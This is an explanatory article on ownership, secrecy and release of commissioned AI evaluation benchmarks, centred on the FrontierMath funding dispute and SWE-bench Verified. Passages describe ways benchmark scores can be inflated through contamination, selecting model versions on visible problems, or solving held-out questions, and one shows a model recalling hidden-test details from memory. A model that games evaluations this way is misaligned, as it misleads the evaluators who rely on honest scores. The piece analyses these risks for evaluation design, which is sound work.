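# Who owns the safety tools and tests that outside evaluators build for AI developers, and what gets released

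## What outside evaluators make, and which rights attach to it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train general-purpose AI models, rely on outside organisations for part of their safety testing. These outside evaluators write test questions, build the software that runs a model through them, develop ways to inspect a model's internal workings, and report what they find. They include non-profit research groups, companies and government institutes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to develop an evaluation: a government leads the work, a government works with contractors, a third party works on a grant, or an AI company does it directly. The last two can overlap, because a developer can also pay a third party to build a test for the developer's own models.

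Suppose a developer pays a group of chemists to write 400 questions that measure whether a model could help someone make a dangerous compound. The chemists deliver the questions, the answers and a program that runs the test. May they sell the same test to a rival developer? May the developer show the questions to the engineers who train its next model? If the model does alarmingly well, may the chemists tell anyone? May either party publish the questions, answers and program online?

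Each question can have a different answer, and the first place to look is the contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically give assessors access to non-public information under custom contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. General law decides any point the contract leaves open, sometimes in ways the paying party would not expect.

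### Four products

The simplest product is a set of test items with their answers, such as a chemistry question and the number that counts as correct. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is a benchmark, and it is used to compare models. Test items lose their value once the wrong party reads them. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and that text can include a question that someone has posted with its answer. When test items or answers appear in a model's training data, evaluators call it contamination. It inflates the model's score because the model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

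The usual defence is a held-out set, test items that the evaluator keeps from the developer so that a score on them cannot come from training on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in a series by government evaluation bodies, recommends that evaluators never share a benchmark in full. If a model does much better on the public items than on comparable hidden ones, contamination is a likely cause. Because a developer can generate imitations of the released items and train on those, the post concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items reduces the risk substantially. Evaluators still debate how large that proportion should be.

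A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it and records the result. For a coding test, the harness might start a fresh virtual computer, give the model a program with a bug in it, let the model edit files for an hour, and then check whether the repaired program works. It may come with a test environment, such as a mock company network that a model can try to break into without harming anyone. Publishing the general-purpose parts of a harness usually does much less damage to the test than publishing the answers, since the code that starts the virtual computer contains no information about the bug.

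Interpretability methods use a model's internal activity, not only its outputs, to work out what it computes. To build a probe, for example, an evaluator records the numbers inside a model while it processes sentences known to be true or false, then trains a small classifier to tell the two apart from those numbers alone. Trying this on an unreleased model requires access to its internals, which are among the developer's most closely guarded secrets. The work therefore combines the evaluator's technique with the developer's confidential information from the start.

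Findings are the results and conclusions of an evaluation, as distinct from the tool that produced them. Examples are "this model answered 83 of the 100 questions correctly" and "this model's safeguards failed within two hours". A score is a poor finding without its uncertainty and context. The Canadian post uses the 83% score as an example and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87% might be no better. It also recommends that evaluators state what they meant to measure, which model version and settings they tested, and what ties they have to the developer.

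Releasing a tool is separate from publishing the results of using it, though people who argue about "transparency" in AI testing often conflate the two. An evaluator can publish scores while keeping every question secret. For dangerous subjects, the Canadian post recommends roughly that approach, with evaluators withholding the questions but explaining how they created and checked them, perhaps with a few harmless synthetic examples. A group can also release its harness to everyone while a confidentiality clause stops it from reporting how one developer's model behaved in it.

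### Five rights that a contract can divide

At least five rights apply to the chemists' test, so the two sides need to settle more than who "owns" it. They don't have to give them all to the same side.

| Right | What the holder can do | What decides the matter if the contract is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the work | Sell it, license it, stop others from copying it | Copyright and patent law |
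| Seeing it | Read the items, answers or code | Mostly, who has the files |
| Running it on any model | Test a rival's model, or next year's | The owner's permission, plus access to the model |
| Publishing findings | Report scores and conclusions | Confidentiality duties, not copyright |
| Releasing the work itself | Put the items or code in public | The owner's permission, plus any duty of secrecy |

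A licence is permission to use something that another party still owns, and it can be exclusive or non-exclusive. The parties can use licences to divide rights in detail. For example, the chemists could own the test, let the developer run it on its own models for ever, keep 100 of the 400 answers to themselves, and promise not to publish any score until the developer has had a month to respond. Or the developer could own everything and license the test back to the chemists so that they can run it on other companies' models.

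US law expressly allows this sort of splitting. Under section 201 of the Copyright Act, an owner can transfer any one of the exclusive rights in a copyright and keep the rest (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 2*). Section 202 treats owning the copyright in a work as distinct from owning a copy of it, which matters a good deal for held-out sets. Delivering a file does not transfer the copyright, and a buyer of the copyright does not also get the physical object that holds the work unless the parties agree otherwise. A developer could therefore own the copyright in a benchmark and still have no copy of the answers, if the contract left the only drive that holds them with the evaluator. For the same reason, making the evaluator the owner by contract does not prevent contamination once the developer has the file.

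### Who owns a commissioned test in US law

Copyright belongs at first to the author, who is usually the person who created the work. When employees create something within the scope of their jobs, their employer counts as the author. So if the chemists are employees of a small evaluation company, that company owns the 400 questions from the moment its staff write them down. Paying for the questions does not make the developer their owner. For that, the developer needs either an assignment or a valid "work made for hire" agreement.

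An assignment is a written transfer of ownership. Under Section 204 of the Act, a transfer of copyright is invalid unless the owner or the owner's agent has signed a document recording it, so a paid invoice or a spoken agreement is not enough. The payer owns a work made for hire from the start and counts as its author.

The leading case on the second route is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A charity for homeless people had asked a sculptor, James Earl Reid, to make a Nativity scene with homeless figures. The charity supplied the idea, rejected some of his proposals, insisted on a shopping cart, built the base and paid him $15,000. Nobody signed a contract or mentioned copyright. When the two sides disagreed about a planned tour of the statue, each registered the copyright. The charity argued that Reid was in effect its employee because it had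 controlled the work.

The Court disagreed, holding that "employee" has its ordinary meaning in the law of agency. That meaning depends on the skill the job requires, who supplies the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hiring party can assign further projects, how it pays, and whether it provides benefits and withholds tax. Reid was a skilled worker who used his own tools in his own studio, on a single job of less than two months. He was therefore an independent contractor, and the charity did not own his work under the work-for-hire rules, even though it had directed him in detail.

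An AI developer that commissions a benchmark is in a similar position to the charity. It doesn't become the owner by choosing the subject, setting the difficulty, or reading drafts and sending them back. The answer is slightly less clear for an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or employees. Those staff may spend months on the developer's premises using its equipment, and both facts count towards treating them as the developer's employees. Their salaries and benefits still come from the evaluator, which counts against it. No single factor decides the question, so a careful contract would state who owns the work rather than leave it to a court.

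Independent contractors can also produce works made for hire. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's guidance circular *Works Made for Hire*, the work must fall into one of nine categories, and a written agreement signed by all parties must expressly call it a work made for hire. Most of the categories come from publishing and film, such as translations, atlases and parts of motion pictures, but two are "a test" and "answer material for a test".

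No US court appears to have decided whether a benchmark for AI models counts as "a test". The plain meaning fits well, since a benchmark is a set of questions with right answers. A commissioned benchmark also fits fairly closely the purpose that the Supreme Court found behind the nine categories, which is to cover works that people usually prepare at the instance, direction and risk of a publisher or producer. One could argue that Congress had examinations for human beings in mind when it passed the statute in 1976, but that argument seems weaker, because nothing in the category's wording limits who or what takes the test. The nearest litigation is *Evox v. Stanford*, a copyright suit over ImageNet, a collection of nearly 14 million images that researchers used in an annual computer-vision competition (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Was ImageNet Offered Illegally?*, 2026). Stanford has pleaded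 fair use. A ruling on that defense would bear on whether a benchmark's makers may use other people's material, but it would not settle whether the benchmark belongs to the group that wrote it or the company that paid for it.

Harnesses are harder to fit into the list because software is not on it. BakerHostetler's *Can Software Be Created As A Work-For-Hire?* (2016) found four federal trial courts that had fitted commissioned software into the categories "compilation" or "contribution to a collective work", on the grounds that programmers assemble most systems from many separate pieces. The law firm gave these decisions little weight as precedent because most of the relevant remarks were not necessary to the outcome and no appeals court had settled the matter. In one of the four cases, *Stanacard v. Rubard*, the payer still lost on this issue because it lacked evidence that both sides had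 intended a work made for hire before the programmer wrote the code. BakerHostetler advised putting both work-for-hire wording and an express assignment into the contract, so that the assignment takes effect if the work-for-hire wording fails. That still looks like the sensible course for a payer that wants to own a harness.

A developer that forgets to secure ownership of software it commissions may still have the right to use it. Kevin Gagnon, an independent contractor, wrote six programs for an insurance-marketing company that paid him over $2 million in four years, mostly for other services. When the relationship ended, he demanded $1.75 million for the right to go on using the programs. In *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that the company already had an unlimited, non-exclusive implied licence. The company had requested the programs, Gagnon had made and delivered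 them, and his conduct at the time showed that he intended the company to use, keep and modify them. Applied to a harness, the rule would let the developer keep running and changing the software, while the evaluator would still own it and could license it to a rival developer, subject to any promise of confidentiality.

Two complications are specific to benchmarks. First, when many freelance experts write the questions for a test, each initially owns the copyright in their own. Without an express transfer, section 201 gives the organisation that compiles the questions only a presumed privilege to reproduce each one in that collection, its revisions and later works in the same series. The evaluator therefore cannot assign copyright in the questions to a developer unless the experts have transferred it to the evaluator. Second, models can now write test items. According to a lawyer in the Daily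 Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*, the Copyright Office took the view in January 2025 that no copyright exists in something created with no human involvement. Assigning copyright in items created that way would transfer nothing, though a person's selection and arrangement of them might still be protected.

Copyright mostly doesn't cover findings and methods. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, copyright covers the expression of an idea or fact but not the underlying procedures, methods or discoveries. It protects an evaluator's written report but not the fact that a model scored 83%, and the code for a probe but not the idea of training a classifier on a model's internal activity. A developer that owns a benchmark therefore has no copyright claim against someone who only reports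 a score on it. To keep the score confidential, the developer needs a confidentiality clause or control over who can test the model.

### The United Kingdom

British law has much the same default rules, but they are simpler. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is the first owner, an employer owns what its employees make in the course of their employment, and an assignment must be in writing and signed by the owner. The Act has no list of commissioned works that the payer can own from the outset. "Work made for hire" is an American term with no settled effect in English law, so a developer that wants to own a benchmark should ask for an assignment rather than rely on that label alone.

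English courts can also imply a licence for the client, and they tend to keep it narrow. In *Robin Ray v Classic FM* (1998), a music consultant had catalogued recordings for a British radio station. The High Court held that he owned the copyright in his catalogue and that the station could use it for broadcasting in Britain but could not license it to stations abroad. By analogy, a developer that paid a London evaluator for a test of one model family might have no right to pass the test on to a partner company. Classic FM got narrower rights than Gagnon's client did in California, although both results depended on what the parties had evidently intended.

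### Secrets, patents and what the contractor brought with it

Secrecy protects a held-out set better than copyright does. Copyright prevents copying, but a developer's engineers could read the questions, learn which answers score well and adjust the training without copying anything. Trade-secret law protects the information itself. In the US and the UK, information broadly qualifies if it has commercial value because others do not know it and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publication permanently ends this protection, even if the release was a mistake.

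The reasonable steps mattered in Gagnon's case. He had kept his source code on the client's computers and obtained no promise of confidentiality from the client's staff, and his trade-secret claim failed along with his copyright claim. Filewrapper's *Absent evidence of intent to the contrary, custom software purchaser retains license* (2008) explains that the trade-secret claim failed because a licence to modify the source code implied access to whatever secrets it contained. An evaluator that installs its whole test on a developer's servers without written restrictions risks losing trade-secret protection in the same way.

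Secrecy also protects the developer. An evaluator who looks inside an unreleased model learns things the developer has good reason to keep secret, so contracts often include a redaction right, which lets the developer have confidential information removed from the evaluator's report. If the contract defines confidential information broadly enough, the developer can also have embarrassing results removed.

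Patents matter mainly for interpretability methods and novel test systems, because a patent can cover a technical process and copyright cannot. Both countries restrict patents on abstract or purely mathematical ideas, so many methods would not qualify. By default, the right to patent an independent contractor's invention again belongs first to the inventor or the inventor's employer, and a client needs a written agreement to take it over. Publishing a method before filing an application generally rules out a European or British patent, while US law gives the inventor a year after publication to file. A payer hoping for a patent therefore has a reason unrelated to safety to delay a paper.

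Most evaluators bring existing work to a job. A group may bring a harness it has developed over three years, then write 200 new tasks and make a few improvements to the harness for one developer. Lawyers call what a party brings its background intellectual property, and what it makes on the job its foreground intellectual property. If the contract assigns "all work product" to the developer, the developer could own the improvements as well as the tasks, and the evaluator could be unable to use the current version of its own software for the next client.

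Gagnon and his client exchanged drafts on this point. Under his draft, he would own everything he produced and give the client a non-exclusive licence. The client wanted sole ownership of everything he produced, except code that the two sides had agreed and documented as his. Neither draft became a contract, but the client's exception is still a useful model for an evaluator if it lists its own code before work begins, when it can still show what it brought.

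### Payer, maker or public

The legal defaults favour the maker, but a developer with money and good lawyers can contract around nearly all of them. People hold three main views on what the parties should agree.

One view is that the developer that pays for the work should own it. The developer took the financial risk, may have disclosed secrets to make the work possible, and might not pay if a competitor could get the result for free. OpenAI, for instance, owns the problems it commissioned for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI. But the developer then owns a test of its own models. It can refuse to let anyone run the benchmark on rival models, and if it holds the answers, outsiders have to trust that it has not trained on them.

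Others would leave ownership with the maker. An evaluator that owns its test can run it on every developer's models, which makes scores comparable, and can improve it from one job to the next. But a maker can be as secretive as whoever paid for the test, particularly if its business is selling the test. Its ownership also does little for the public if it has signed away the right to report the results.

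The remaining answer is that safety tools and results should go to the public, whoever paid. Other researchers could then find errors in a test and repeat the work. The Canadian post's default is maximum transparency, but it lists three things to hold back: dangerous content, techniques for defeating safeguards, and test sets at risk of contamination. It also distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the full details to fix a fault. So a workable rule would have to treat the products differently, because the case for public release is strong for findings and most harnesses but weak for the answers to a test still in use.

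## FrontierMath: a benchmark owned by the developer that paid for it

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of several hundred original problems. OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and has advertised its models' scores on them.

The problems range from undergraduate level to current research. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so that a program can mark it. One public problem, as Epoch first worded it, had the answer 281718171540. Nobody would guess that number, so whether a correct answer shows mathematical ability depends largely on who has seen the solutions.

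### From the commission to the apology

Before November 2024, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch had approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot.

Epoch recruited mathematicians to write the problems and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The news site The Decoder reported that these agreements covered only the confidentiality of the problems, and that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch told some of them that an AI developer was paying, but it didn't do so systematically or name the developer.

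Epoch published its FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, when other models were scoring below 2% on the benchmark, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 could get over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute" settings, which let the model do far more computation on each problem (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

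Those facts came out in January 2025, after critics had raised the matter online. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported a claim by Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them, she said, weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Her account covers only six people, but Epoch also conceded that many contributors had been unaware of the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians.

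Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI required it to get permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement, which is why the November paper did not name OpenAI. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. However, Epoch acknowledged that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for not telling every mathematician.

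### What each side got

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems. It can read every problem statement and all the solutions except those to the 50 problems in the held-out set. Epoch was still finalising that set in January 2025, so nobody could have used it to check the 25% claim when OpenAI made it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the held-out test was done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

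Although OpenAI owns the problems, Epoch may run them on any company's models and publish the results. Epoch may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing, so it can't publish the set or give it to a rival developer without that agreement. Running the test also takes some care, because Epoch has to send the questions to the servers that run the model. For data security, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

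The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. A spoken agreement can be binding, but its exact terms are hard to prove later, and outsiders have no text to read. To put the promise in writing, the parties would have had to decide what counted as training, which isn't obvious, though a written agreement still wouldn't have let anyone verify compliance.

Suppose OpenAI has ten candidate versions of a model. It runs each on the 250 problems whose solutions it can see, keeps the version that does best, makes ten variations on that one and repeats the process. Even though no FrontierMath answer enters the training data, the final score will be somewhat inflated because OpenAI selected the model for doing well on those problems. A rival that gets one score from Epoch after finishing its model can't select versions this way.

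Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied on X that the company had used FrontierMath data in any way to guide its work on o3 or o1, an earlier reasoning model. The denial is broader than the verbal promise because it covers the selection process above as well as training on the answers. The timing gives it some support, since o3 was announced only six weeks after Epoch's paper, although OpenAI may have received problems before the paper appeared. But the denial comes from an interested party, outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't cover any model after o3.

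### "Typical of commissioned work"

Epoch defended OpenAI's ownership of the questions and access to the solutions as "typical of commissioned work". Clients probably do usually negotiate such terms, although the legal default in the US and the UK favours the maker.

The argument that a sponsor needs something its competitors can't get for free is somewhat persuasive here, because specialists have to be paid to write the problems and other specialists to check them. If FrontierMath would realistically have been much smaller, or not existed at all, without OpenAI's money, then the public gained from the deal by getting independent scores for the leading developers' models on a very hard test.

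But this only shows that OpenAI should have got something valuable, which could have been a permanent licence to run 250 problems on its own models, with Epoch as the owner. Because OpenAI instead got ownership and a veto on sharing, it also controls third parties' access. Epoch needs its consent to let a university department check the solutions or to sell the same 250 problems to Anthropic. OpenAI was also not the only funder. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for further testing and a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on a subset of the problems. A human baseline makes the benchmark more useful to everyone, but it also raises the value of something OpenAI owns.

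Epoch's phrase also treats ownership and access to the answers as one thing, but access needs its own justification. A driving school that commissions a mock exam needs the answers to mark its pupils' attempts, but it shouldn't have them if the same paper is also the official driving test. FrontierMath was useful to OpenAI as a mock exam and to everyone else as the official one. The usual practice for commissioned work doesn't settle which use should take priority, because most commissioned work isn't a test of the client.

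Keeping the sponsor secret is even harder to defend on these grounds. OpenAI could have owned every problem and still been named on the first page of the November paper. It may have reasonably wanted to keep its involvement in the benchmark quiet until it was ready to present o3. But readers of the paper had a stronger interest in knowing that one of the developers Epoch would be testing had paid for the test.

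The mathematicians are a separate case because they wrote the problems, and OpenAI's ownership depends on rights that passed from them to Epoch and then to OpenAI. The natural time to tell them where those rights are going is when they sign them away. Before agreeing, a contributor would want to know who is paying, who will own the problems, who can read the solutions, and whether a developer may use them to improve a model. The last question matters a lot to some people. A mathematician who worries that AI is advancing too fast might gladly help measure it but refuse to write problems that one company can use to improve its models. Another might charge OpenAI more than they would charge a research institute.

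Epoch has promised to let future contributors see information about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish it without being asked. The pledge is an improvement, but it doesn't mention permitted uses, the weakest part of the verbal promise to Epoch.

It is less clear how much the terms hurt rival developers. They didn't keep rivals off the leaderboard, and xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath. Epoch AI states that it signed no non-disclosure agreement for that job and publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, with technical failures on 8 of the 48 problems. Rivals lacked the practice material that OpenAI had. Any advantage this gave OpenAI wasn't enough to keep it in first place, because an Anthropic model led the table in June 2026, but nobody can say how OpenAI's models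 would have scored without it.

### Why o3 later scored 10%

Epoch ran its own test of the publicly released o3 and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI had announced a score of 25% four months earlier.

Epoch AI offered three possible reasons for the difference between OpenAI's score and its own. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computation, or the difference might come from the problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch used a later set of 290. The version of the model that OpenAI tested in December also had more computing power behind it than the one it released. The December announcement included a second, lower score, which BusinessGhana notes was in line with Epoch's result. Someone from Epoch made a similar point in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, saying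 that the announcements of o3 and its smaller sibling o3-mini each gave one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more, and that o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's test.

So the gap is poor evidence that OpenAI cheated. The released o3 solved about one in ten of the 290 problems in Epoch's test. OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems, so if it had trained the released o3 on the solutions it had, o3 should have done well in that test too.

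The episode does illustrate a drawback of giving a developer the answers. OpenAI could run the test on a model nobody else had, with a harness and an amount of computing power it chose itself, and announce the higher number on a livestream. Epoch took no part in that run, and for four months the public had no independent score to compare with OpenAI's.

### What 50 held-out problems can detect

A gap between scores on the visible and held-out problems can be a sign of contamination, but scores on two sets of problems will rarely be identical even when nobody has cheated.

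Take 250 visible problems and 50 held-out ones of equal difficulty, and a model whose true success rate is 25% on both. The standard error of the difference between its two scores, which measures how far luck alone typically pushes them apart, is

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. For that, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, and 1.96 × 6.7 is about 13 points.

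Thirteen points is a lot at this level of performance. Suppose a model solves 70 of the 250 visible problems, or 28%. At the same rate it would solve 14 of the 50 held-out problems. Epoch would have a significant result only if the model solved 7 or fewer, half the expected number.

A single comparison therefore has only a modest chance of catching real inflation. If training on the solutions inflated the visible score by 5 points, the comparison would reach significance only about one time in nine. An inflation of 13 points would reach significance about half the time, and Epoch would have an 80% chance of detecting one of around 19 points. Adding visible problems would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out problems. Even with an unlimited number of visible problems, the threshold for significance would still be 12 points. Splitting the 300 problems evenly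 would lower the threshold to just under 10 points, but the sponsor would then get solutions to only 150.

A held-out set of this size would therefore easily expose a model that had memorised the 250 answers and could solve only a tenth of new problems. It is bad at detecting the mild inflation that comes from picking the best of ten versions, which is more likely than such gross cheating.

OpenAI can read the statements of the held-out problems, a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. It could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, or have a model attempt each one hundreds of times and train on the most common answer. Scores on both sets would then rise together, and comparing them would reveal nothing. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but a held-out set should ideally make it impossible.

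OpenAI later commissioned an expansion, Tier 4, which has better terms in this respect. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, while Epoch holds back both for the other 20. On Epoch's view of commissioned work, OpenAI would own these problems too.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* has since reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. For samples of this size, the formula gives a threshold of about 15 points, so the 10-point gap falls short. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly −5 to 25 points, a range that includes both no advantage and a large one.

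On Tier 4, the model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it had never seen (55%), which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch describes this difference as not significant either. The 30-point gap exceeds the threshold of about 28 points given by the formula above, but that formula is unreliable for counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which supports Epoch's description.

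Epoch could learn more from the same problems by comparing developers. If Anthropic's models, which have had access to none of the solutions, also scored 10 points lower on the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, the likely explanation would be that those 53 problems are harder. If only OpenAI's models showed the gap, across repeated releases, it would be more reasonable to suspect that OpenAI's access to the other solutions had raised its scores.

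### Errors, and then a ceiling

Errors in the problems turned out to be a more obvious defect than contamination. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after people checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a new version, released on 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, including 43 in Tier 4.

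Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models on the new version, but the ranking stayed much the same. The older percentages were therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics any of them could do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The errors had remained for a year and a half in a set that few people could read. Publishing the solutions would probably have exposed many of them sooner, but it would also have ruined the test. Showing the solutions to a dozen outside referees under a confidentiality agreement would have been a sensible compromise, but Epoch would have needed OpenAI's written permission. If Epoch had owned the benchmark, it wouldn't have needed permission, though ownership wouldn't have guaranteed accuracy, as Epoch's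 experience with a benchmark of its own would show.

By September 2026, the top score on the corrected Tier 4 was close to 100%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new flagship model, OpenAI claims a score of 98%, which leaves about one problem unsolved in a set this small. OpenAI describes the tier as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them.

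Contamination can do little further damage to a saturated test, which no longer separates the leading models, and publishing the problems would let outsiders examine the corrections and reassess the old scores. But the test is still useful for comparing weaker models, which score well below the ceiling. Hard problems with expert solutions also make good training material, which OpenAI may not want to give its competitors. Twelve problems were public as of the June update. The rest stay private unless OpenAI agrees to release them, and Epoch, in describing the contract, mentions no date or score at which OpenAI must do so.

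### The terms Epoch chose later

Epoch has since built two more mathematics benchmarks on different terms. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which began as a pilot in early 2026, consists of problems that no human or machine had solved. Anyone can read the problems, but the verifiers, programs that each check whether a proposed solution to one problem works, are private. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the project with a grant, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch is the sole owner.

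OpenAI still helps fund the benchmark, because Epoch sells access to the verifiers and spends the proceeds on expanding the benchmark, mostly on paying mathematicians. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026, and the benchmark's home page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, still listed no other in the autumn. The money now buys access on different terms. In the launch post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch committed to offering access on uniform terms and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell both Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Contributors can keep working on their own problems without restriction.

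These terms answer most of the objections to the 2024 contract. Paying still has some advantage, because a developer with a verifier can let its model try thousands of solutions and train it on the verdicts. A rival can buy a verifier too, if it can afford the fee. The verifiers have also had faults, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers wouldn't reliably have recognised a correct solution.

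For the newest benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 68 statements, 50 come from Google DeepMind's open-source library of formal conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The conjectures and the harness are on a public website, and nothing is kept secret. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. The paper doesn't name a funder.

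| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Open Problems | Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | OpenAI | OpenAI | Schmidt Sciences, plus buyers of the verifiers | Not stated in the paper |
| Who owns it | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI, which commissioned it | Epoch | Anyone can download it |
| What is secret | Nearly all problems and solutions | Nearly all problems and solutions | The verifiers | Nothing |
| OpenAI's access | Every statement, most solutions | 28 of the original 48 private problems, with solutions | Bought the verifiers on terms open to all | Same as everyone's |

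The Erdős benchmark consists of open conjectures, whose answers nobody knows yet, so a sponsor could not have bought exclusive access to the answers. But once someone solves a conjecture, the proof can enter later models' training data, and Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving solved conjectures out when comparing those models. The approach also needs questions whose answers a computer can check with certainty. Mathematics has many, but a test of whether a model would help someone make a dangerous compound has to rely on answers that experts already know, and someone has to keep those answers private.

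## Public, partly private and secret tests: SWE-bench, virology questions and encrypted evaluation

Few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI can read FrontierMath, but anyone can read SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI put all 500 problems online in August 2024, along with the correct repairs and the program that marks a model's attempts. Other test makers have chosen something in between. In 2026 an evaluator tested a Google model with questions that Google wasn't supposed to be able to read.

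### SWE-bench Verified: everything public

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Each problem begins with a fault that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, then edits that code. The harness runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while the other checks that the edits haven't broken anything that used to work.

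OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own risk assessments but found that some problems were close to impossible. One hidden test, for example, required the exact wording of a warning message that the bug report never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious defect, which removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI and the researchers who built SWE-bench then published 500 of the rest, along with all the ratings, the rating instructions and a more reliable harness.

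OpenAI's GPT-4o had a best score of 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Models also did better when OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come just from keeping the easy ones. The old test had made models look weaker than they were, which is more dangerous in a risk assessment than making them look stronger. OpenAI could discover this because SWE-bench's problems were public, but it acknowledged that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of them already.

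Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the bug report, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

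OpenAI chose to review problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure isn't an estimate for the whole test. It corresponds to 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the test's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, so there was little room left above 80.9% for real improvement.

GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a widely used package for building websites. The hidden tests for that problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

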